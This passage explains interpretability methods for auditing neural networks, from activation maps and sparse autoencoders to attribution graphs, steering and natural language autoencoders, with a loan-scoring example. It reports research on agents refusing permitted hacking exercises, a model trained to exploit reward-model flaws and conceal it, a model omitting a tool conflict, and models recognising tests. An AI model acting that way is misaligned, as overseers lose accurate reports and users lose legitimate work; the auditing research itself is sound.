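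A recognisable picture is not necessarily better evidence about the network. VITAL starts with real photographs of the category, so some of the improvement may come from the photographs. Görgün and colleagues similarly criticise methods that use a separate image generator, because it is unclear which parts of the picture came from the generator. Their study also compared synthetic pictures only with one another.

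An auditor can instead look at the real photographs that activate a unit most, which takes less work. Borowski and colleagues compared such photographs with synthetic images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw examples for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic examples and 92 percent with real ones, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

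Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants predicted which of two patches of an image would change a unit's activation more when covered. They were right 60 percent of the time without examples, 68 percent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 percent with other kinds of example, such as real photographs. Both experiments used older methods of making synthetic images, and VITAL might do better. For now, real photographs are the better place to start, and synthetic images are most useful for suggesting what the photographs might have in common.

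### Clusters that are not there

Activations are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so any method of showing them on a two-dimensional screen has to distort some distances. The same problem arises when the twelve numbers of a clock face are projected straight down onto a horizontal line. If the clock has a radius of 1, then 9 lands at −1 and its neighbours 8 and 10 land at −0.87, while 2, 3 and 4 bunch together at the other end. The numbers appear to form a cluster at each end of the line, although they are evenly spaced around the clock. 12 and 6 land on the same point, although they are on opposite sides of the clock.

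UMAP, a popular method for drawing such maps, links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close together and others move apart. This often preserves neighbourhoods well, but it can separate true neighbours or show a gap where the data have none. The distance between two far-apart clusters may mean little.

Shan Carter and colleagues used such maps in Activation Atlases, published in 2019. They collected activations from a million images, arranged them on a flat map and divided the map into a grid. They then averaged the activations in each cell and used feature visualisation to draw the average. The atlas suggested that an image network used noodles to tell a wok from a frying pan. When the researchers pasted noodles onto pictures of frying pans, the network often classified the pictures as woks, a result that did not depend on whether the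 map's distances were right.

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool for checking a UMAP map against a second view. They studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Two features related to music albums were nearest neighbours in the original data, but UMAP placed them apart on the map.

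The second view is a graph called a ball mapper. It surrounds selected points with balls of a fixed radius until every point is inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a point. In the middle layers of the language model, where UMAP showed two large clusters, the ball mapper showed several smaller ones. One node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, on the border between food and animals.

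The graph also has a weakness, because the chosen radius affects which points are grouped together. Yan and colleagues let users adjust the radius, but they did not test whether people draw better conclusions with both views. Before treating a cluster of refused applicants as a group, an auditor should check their distances in the original data or redraw the map with other settings.

### Exploring a language model's features

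A sparse autoencoder can produce too many features to inspect individually. ConceptViz applies one to each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and each produces 16,384 features, for a total of more than 400,000. It takes short descriptions of the features from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring them. A language model wrote each description after seeing passages that activate the feature.

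Li and colleagues illustrate ConceptViz with a search for features related to plants. The user types "plant", and the system suggests a more specific query about cultivation and agriculture. It compares the query with all the feature descriptions and ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches each contains. The user chooses layer 4, which ranks highly, and opens a map of its features. After zooming in on a group labelled environmental, the user finds feature 983, whose description includes "plants and plant-related topics".

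So far, the user has relied entirely on descriptions, which may be wrong. Even the map arranges features by the similarity of their descriptions, so two neighbours may do different things in the model. The next view compares each description with the feature's behaviour. It ranks passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match its description. If the description is good, the passages lie near a diagonal line.

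One passage is far from the line because it activates the feature strongly but matches the description poorly. The user opens it and finds that "plant" means a factory in the passage. This suggests that the feature mostly responds to the word "plant", though it is also associated with vegetation.

The user first tests the idea on new sentences containing "plant", which activate the feature as expected. The user then steers the model by adding different amounts of the feature to its activations as it continues a sentence about a beautiful garden. Larger amounts produce more plants and botanical words, while negative amounts move the text towards the surroundings and emotions.

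These tests support a connection with both the word "plant" and its botanical meaning, but they do not separate the two very well. A sentence about oaks and ferns that avoids the word would help. The paper's other example includes a test closer to this, in which a superhero feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that the feature represented characters from entertainment franchises, not heroes in general.

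An auditor looking for faults may prefer to start with a model's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by how often the model is wrong when they are active. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, a user could look for features that are active on technology stories the model labels as business.

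Five doctoral students tried it for half an hour each on such a model. They generally found the rankings helpful, but the tool showed only short excerpts from the articles, so they sometimes could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong. The same could easily happen with credit data, where an apparent error may come from a badly recorded repayment. An auditor needs access to the full record as well as the visualisation.

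### Reading what agents did

An AI agent uses tools in a loop to complete a task, and may leave a transcript of thousands of messages, commands and results. Reading transcripts by hand becomes impractical after a few dozen runs. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs, runs "scanners" over the transcripts. A scanner can be a search for a phrase or a language model with instructions about what to look for. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, existing scanners check for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

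*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use log analysis and gives an example in which agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of computer-hacking exercises.

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Find out whether the scores were a fair measure of the agents' ability |
| Organise the transcripts | Remove incomplete runs and standardise the records |
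| Read some of them | Notice agents declining steps as "too dangerous" |
| Refine the question | Ask whether refusals explain the failures |
| Build a scanner | Have a language model sort transcripts into four levels of refusal |
| Validate it | Compare its answers with a researcher's labels |
| Use the results | Count refusals for each model, or run those tasks again |

A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" had found only a few of the refusals, because the agents worded them in many ways. The language-model scanner sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, until the researchers clarified its instructions.

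The scanner chose the right level of refusal for 99 percent of 400 labelled samples, but one researcher wrote all the labels. The researchers also refined the definition of an indirect refusal after looking at the results, then checked the scanner against the same validation set again. A new set of transcripts would have been a stricter test.

Even an excellent scanner can produce many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a lender's AI agent handles 1,000 applications and improperly considers the postcode in 20. A scanner that correctly classifies 99 percent of both the improper cases and the proper ones would flag about 20 of the former and 10 of the latter, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. Someone should read the flagged transcripts before accusing the lender. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts to check for cases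 the scanner missed.

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, automates more of the investigation. If a user asks why one version of an agent does worse than another, Docent compares the two versions' scores, has a language model read the relevant transcripts, groups the failures and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, the tool helped to align Anthropic's Claude 4 and to explain why a newer version of OpenAI's Codex did worse on a set of programming tasks.

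Docent also records the steps of the investigation in a "reading plan". Transluce advises users to open the plan to trace claims back to their sources, and warns that each step can cite only the material passed directly to it. If a conclusion comes from summaries of summaries, an auditor may have to go back through several steps to find the original transcript.

*Transect* (2026) makes the role of the language model explicit by separating scanners that only extract information from those that use a language model to make a judgement. It also notes that reviewers can inspect only what the original log recorded. For example, a scanner cannot recover the documents that a lender's agent retrieved if the log left them out.

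Even a complete transcript lacks the evidence needed to answer some questions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) finds transcripts useful for spotting an agent that may have exploited the scoring system, but recommends a separate review of whether the test itself is sound. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that checks whether an answer follows from the model's written reasoning. Its instructions prohibit conclusions about the model's internal processes, because the written reasoning is also an output and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

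### Liking a tool, understanding a model and finding faults

Researchers often evaluate visual tools by asking people whether they like them. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a tool that animates a small network during training. Green pulses carry activations forward, red pulses carry errors back, and the weights change as the red pulses arrive. In the evaluation, 31 graduate students tried this tool and six others for five to seven minutes each, without set tasks.

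NeuroViz got the highest average usability score, 80.97 out of 100. TensorFlow Playground, a popular teaching tool from Google, scored 77.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. Twelve students named TensorFlow Playground as the most effective tool, and 10 named NeuroViz. Of the 26 who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they thought neural networks were. This is a good sign for teaching, but the study did not test whether students could predict what a network would do or find a mistake in one.

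The ConceptViz study gave participants tasks but reported mainly their opinions. Twelve computer science students, all with experience in language-model research, looked for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and then explored a topic of their own. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. Li and colleagues do not report how many students found the right feature, or whether they would have done as well with another tool.

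Understanding is harder to measure, partly because people can answer questions about a chart without knowing what it means. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten machine-learning practitioners used an explanation tool on a practical task. Most answered the questions successfully but struggled with background concepts, such as how common each category was before the model saw any evidence. The paper recommends a well-designed tutorial even for experienced users.

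The best evidence on finding faults comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, the attribution method described earlier, and others used a simpler type of model with a separate chart for each input. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as can happen when someone fills in missing ages with the average.

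On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but only four noticed the problem with age and only one spotted a job category that appeared under three names. The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense. Several trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

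Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Only 18 percent of all participants gave it a low rating for readiness.

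The survey participants could not explore the data themselves, so the survey provides little evidence about whether interaction would have helped. The first study let people explore, but it was small and used an unfamiliar dataset. An auditor who knows lending well might have been more suspicious of the strange results. Experience seems to matter, since Kaur and colleagues saw that more experienced participants were less eager to deploy a suspicious model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices' use of these tools, while efficiency and caution drove the experts'.

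An audit team could plant faults in the same way to test its own tools and staff. Before the team inspects the lender's model, one member could make a copy in which the postcode counts twice as much for people with no missed payments, and ask the others to find the fault. If they miss it, then not finding a similar fault in the real model is weak evidence that there isn't one.

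## Tracing a language model's computation from its activations

A chart of activations can show an auditor that the income unit was on for the reference applicant and off for the refused one. The postcode unit also differed, so the chart does not show which difference caused the refusal. An auditor with white-box access can find out by changing one activation, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the decision changes.

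### Activation patching

In activation patching, the auditor copies an activation from one run of a network into another run and leaves everything else unchanged. Here are the results of swapping each of the lender's two units.

| Applicant | Patch | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | None | 2·0 − 1 = −1 | refusal |
| Refused | h1 = 4 | 2·4 − 1 = 7 | approval |
| Refused | h2 = 0 | 2·0 − 0 = 0 | refusal |
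| Reference | None | 2·4 − 0 = 8 | approval |
| Reference | h1 = 0 | 2·0 − 0 = 0 | refusal |
| Reference | h2 = 1 | 2·4 − 1 = 7 | approval |

Swapping h1 reverses both decisions, and swapping h2 reverses neither. This is causal evidence about the network because the weights, inputs and other activation stay the same, so only the patch can have changed the score.

The patch does not explain why the income unit was off. For that, the auditor still needs an input attribution or a counterfactual explanation.

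The replacement value must come from the same network. In the rival lender's network, which gives each applicant the same score as the first lender's network does, h1 is 8 for the reference applicant. Patching in a value of 4 there would raise the refused applicant's score only to 3.

A language model has far more activations to patch. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it at each layer. Attention moves information between tokens, while blocks of ordinary units called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's numbers separately. Each patch needs another run of the model. Gradients can estimate the effects of many patches at once, but less accurately (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). The estimates can also miss an effect completely, as the gradient did with the refused applicant's missed payments.

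### Sparse autoencoders

It is easy to name the lender's two units. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated concepts, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation *h* as a list of feature strengths *z*, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

h̃ = W₂z + b₂

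The function f never returns a negative number, and training adjusts the weights W and constants b. The list *z* is often 32 or more times as long as *h*, but most of its entries should be zero. A common training loss is

loss = ‖h − h̃‖² + λ Σ zₖ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty.

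Suppose the lender replaces its network with a language model that stores three concepts in two numbers. A late payment adds (1, 0), self-employment adds (0, 1) and a recent move adds (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) could mean a recent move at strength 2, or a late payment at strength 1.2 together with self-employment at strength 1.6. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the method selects the recent move because its penalty is lower for a total strength of 2 than for 2.8. The applicant may nevertheless be self-employed and have paid late. The method assumes that models represent things sparsely, and it can identify the wrong feature where they do not.

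The penalty also makes the rebuilt activation slightly inaccurate, even in this simple case. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the recent move has a strength of 1.95 instead of 2.

Researchers usually name a feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and may also look at which output tokens it makes more likely. These passages show when the feature activates, but not whether it fails to activate on similar text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new passages resembling those that activate each feature. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the share of its new passages that also activate it.

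Researchers tested an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Flaws in the passages did not explain most of these failures. Human judges called 79 percent of the passages that drew no response "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83 percent for real examples.

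Only about 6 percent of these features did that badly, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four fifths of their sample because those features were too rare or did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. Larger autoencoders also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can replace a general one, so that a "maths" feature stays off when an "algebra" feature is on. If a clear "poor neighbourhood" feature was off for one application, an auditor should not conclude that the model ignored the address.

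### Building an attribution graph

Unlike a list of active features, an attribution graph shows which features affected the answer and how they affected each other, for one prompt and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds the graph from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder predicts each MLP's output rather than reconstructing an activation, and each feature can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and every later one.

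Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a model that is easier to read but only approximates the original. The largest version for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as fixed "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns at the original model's values. The corrected version then gives exactly the original outputs for that prompt.

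Freezing these parts makes the input to each feature a simple sum. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of the source and wₛₜ is how much each unit of that strength adds to the target's input. In a graph for the lender's reference applicant, income sends 4 × 1 = 4 to the income unit, missed payments send 0 × −2 = 0, and the income unit sends 4 × 2 = 8 to the score. A language model's graph works in the same way, with tokens as the inputs and possible next tokens as the outputs.

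Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edge weights and scales them so that the weights of the edges entering each node add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. For example, if a feature supplies half the input to a node that supplies 40 percent of the output, that path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the feature's influence. Starting with the most influential node, the software keeps nodes until their combined influence reaches a chosen share of the total.

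Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt at four thresholds. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is far easier to follow than one with 236, but it accounts for much less of the model's computation. An auditor who presents a simplified graph should therefore report the threshold used to produce it.

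The user explores the pruned graph by clicking on a node to see what feeds into it and what it affects. The user can also group nodes that do the same job into a "supernode". When a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three of its features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three features. They tried to automate grouping, but no method worked in every case, so the diagrams in published work depend partly on human judgment.

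### From Dallas to Austin

The graph describes the transcoder version of the model, and the original may work differently, so researchers treat the edges as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. The open-source library circuit-tracer can build these graphs and run these tests on open-weight models with up to 14 billion weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library and a browser version on Neuronpedia.

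Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the library by repeating an earlier result on Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it correctly completed with "Austin". They then generated the graph, labelled its features by hand, and found a group for Texas, a word that was not in the prompt. This suggested that the model had worked out the state before the capital. When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, they found a similar group for California.

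To test the idea, they returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087. "Sacramento", which had not been among the five most likely words, became the most likely, with a probability of 0.303.

The model evidently uses these features to choose a capital. But the experiment set them to ten times their normal strength, and at that level they may have effects they never have in ordinary use. The patch on the lender's income unit is better evidence because it used a value from a real applicant.

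*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a similar test on Neuronpedia. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", while suppressing those for Texas made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof. At the time, the site limited prompts to 64 tokens, far fewer than a typical loan application contains.

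Such tests do not always go as expected. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one pathway that computed the last digit of the answer and others that estimated its size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model output 98. This fits the graph if the last-digit pathway added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, and the size pathways still worked. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91.

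They also compared the graphs' predicted effects with measured effects across many pairs of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, replicated and extended the work in a joint report hosted by Neuronpedia.

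### What a graph leaves out

By default, an attribution graph includes only active features. For the lender's refused applicant, the income unit receives 2 from income and −4 from missed payments, so it is inactive and left out of the graph. The postcode unit is the only unit that remains, although patching showed that the income unit determined the outcome.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where familiar names suppress the features that represent being unable to answer. They found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". An auditor could similarly compare a refused application with an approved one to look for suppressed features.

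Error nodes are a more obvious gap. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 21.7 percent, and nobody can interpret what the error nodes contain. Unusual text makes the problem worse. When the researchers asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

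Freezing attention also hides how the model computed its attention patterns. When the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature on option B, 1945, but omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add them to the graph. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a version of circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia.

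### Graphs that change with small choices

The features in a graph depend on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Two auditors using transcoders of different sizes could therefore draw quite different graphs of the same decision.

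Many autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose one keeps two features, and the scores are 5, 3.1 and 3.0. If a small intervention lowers the second score to 2.9, the second feature is set to zero and the third replaces it. A standard attribution graph predicts only a small decline in the second feature and does not predict that the third becomes active.

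Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that switching off one feature in small language models changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. For one pair of autoencoders, the typical error in the predicted change was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Selecting the features again after the intervention reduced the error to 0.121. However, the corrected graph was worse than the original at predicting the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

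Li also trained autoencoders from different random starting points and found that much of a graph was lost when it was moved from one autoencoder to another. The missing features were mostly just below the cut-off. These results come mainly from autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features. One that kept every positive score had much less of this problem, so the figures may not apply to the transcoders used in the Dallas example.

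Tracing a model's computation may not require training a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP units can describe its activations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they built a circuit-tracing method on those units. The results would then not depend on how an autoencoder was trained, but someone would still have to work out what each unit represents.

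### Neuronpedia and the Jacobian lens

In late November 2026, Neuronpedia covered more than 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to recent versions of Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Users could search more than 50 million features and similar directions in the models' activations. That month the site also added 8.6 million individual units from nine models.

| Tool | What a user can do |
|---|---|
| Feature search | Find features by description, or by running text through a model |
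| Circuit tracer | Generate, prune and test attribution graphs |
| Steering | Change activations along a feature or a custom direction |
| HeadVis | Browse more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens |
| Jacobian lens | List the words that an activation tends to lead to |
| Natural language autoencoder | Get a written description of an activation |

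The site covers only models whose weights are public. An auditor of a lender's private model would need its weights and would have to run the tools separately. According to Neuronpedia, a January 2026 update made circuit-tracer work with any model in Transformers, a widely used software library, but someone still has to train transcoders for each model.

The Jacobian lens needs much less preparation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to an activation *h* in one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer. The lens then converts the activation into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

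J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to earlier layers, as if every layer stored information the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for the differences between layers.

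Neuronpedia illustrates the lens by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top word in the lens is "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. By July 2026 the site offered ready-made lenses for 36 models. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, introduced an improved version called J++ in October.

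The average can differ from the value in any one case. In the lender's network, the gradient for income is 0 for the refused applicant and 2 for the reference applicant, so the average of 1 is wrong for both. Gurnee and colleagues average deliberately because they want to know what an activation generally leads the model to output.

The basic lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls it a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens and notes that it reveals little about how a model computes the concepts the lens finds. An auditor could use it to find that "risky" was near the top of the lens's list at the end of an applicant's address, but would need patching or an attribution graph to find out why.

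### Natural language autoencoders

A single word is often too vague to be useful, and a graph takes time to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer takes one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
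- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Training aims to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − R(text)‖²

Here R is the reconstructor and *text* is the description. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. Their finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their loss was 20 to 40 percent of the loss from guessing the average.

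This loss does not reward a description for being true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, which brought the variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its usual style. To check for a hidden code, they shuffled the finished descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

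### Case studies with Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and checked several findings by other means.

In one case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any obvious clue in the question. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

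In another case, the researchers rigged the model's code-running tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to mislead anyone.

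The rhyme experiment tested whether researchers could use a description to change the model's behaviour. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model usually finished the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two results.

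With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the lines most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". These problems may have arisen because the researchers changed the wrong layer, the information was spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor was too inaccurate. Replacing the activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where earlier work had identified the right layer.

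Another experiment provides partial evidence against the possibility that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but hidden instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, without adding any mention of odd numbers. Steering the model with the difference between the two versions produced more odd answers. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's publicly available service.

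The descriptions also contained signs that the model was treating some tasks as tests, even when its answers did not mention this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26 percent of problems in a popular programming benchmark, and less than 1 percent of real conversations.

These percentages depend on the counting method: the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. In a blackmail scenario, this method found fewer cases than reading the model's own written text did. The comparison between tests and real use is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

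### Looking for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents said that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

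An auditing agent, a language model with tools for investigating another model, had to discover what connected these habits. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders helped agents find features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

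This is a real improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time, and they did not find significantly more of the individual habits. The researchers also chose the layer using earlier work on the same model, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. When they trained the autoencoder on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific habits but not the reward model. Benchmarks with a range of altered models give a better idea of how these tools compare.

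### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. In the rhyme experiment, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another correctly identified a text as being about Korean historical records but named a source the text did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, although reconstruction improved.

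Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing a true statement usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual statement was true.

All these checks compare a description with text that the researchers could read, so they cannot test statements about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might describe a plausible motive that the activation does not encode. It might also omit information that it cannot put into words. A sparse autoencoder is less flexible, so it is probably less likely to add information that the activation does not contain.

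Model size may matter as well. Neuronpedia found a version for a model with 1.5 billion weights surprisingly workable for simple concepts, but could not reproduce the rhyme result with it.

Describing the activations at every token of a 500-token loan application, at a single layer, would take about 250,000 tokens of output, so an auditor would probably select a few positions, such as the end of the address and the last token before the decision. Suppose a description mentions distrust of the neighbourhood. The auditor can confirm that the application contains the address, but the description alone is poor evidence that distrust affected the decision. A much better test would be to replace the activations at the address with those from an otherwise identical application with a different address, and check whether the refusal becomes an approval.

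## Auditing with changes to the internals and with AI investigators

Swapping activations between two applications works well for an address, which appears in a known place in the text. Gender is harder to test this way, because a language model may infer it from a name, a job or a style of writing. An auditor with white-box access can instead steer the model, making its activations represent gender more or less strongly without changing the application's text. This still requires the auditor to suspect that gender affects the model's output, whereas auditing agents can look for faults that nobody has suggested, with or without access to the internals.

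### Six steps from context to verdict

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) turned steering into a complete audit procedure. One of their examples is a bank that uses a language model to rate loan applicants.

| Step | What the auditor does | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Establish who uses the model, on what inputs and for what decision | The model labels applicants "Good" or "Bad" credit risks |
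| Requirement | State whether the output should depend on a concept | Gender should make no difference beyond a small threshold, ε |
| Templates | Write test inputs that resemble real ones | Turn credit records into descriptions in ordinary language |
| Steering vector | Find the direction in the activations that represents the concept | Use sentences with masculine and feminine associations |
| Test | Steer each input by different amounts and record the outputs | Leave gender out of each profile, steer, and record the probability of "Bad" |
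| Verdict | Compare the average effect with the threshold | The model passes if the effect is no larger than ε |

Some requirements set a minimum effect instead of a maximum. For example, a university would want its admissions model to respond to grades, so the model would pass only if grades had an effect of at least ε.

To find the gender direction, Cyberey and colleagues run sentences through the model and measure how much more strongly it associates each one with women than with men. They subtract the average activation for neutral sentences from each sentence's activation, then combine the results, giving more weight to sentences with stronger associations. ChatGPT wrote the sentences, which reflect common stereotypes. For race, the researchers use sentences in African American Language, a dialect, and in mainstream white American English.

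The test then changes each activation *h*:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv, with ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂

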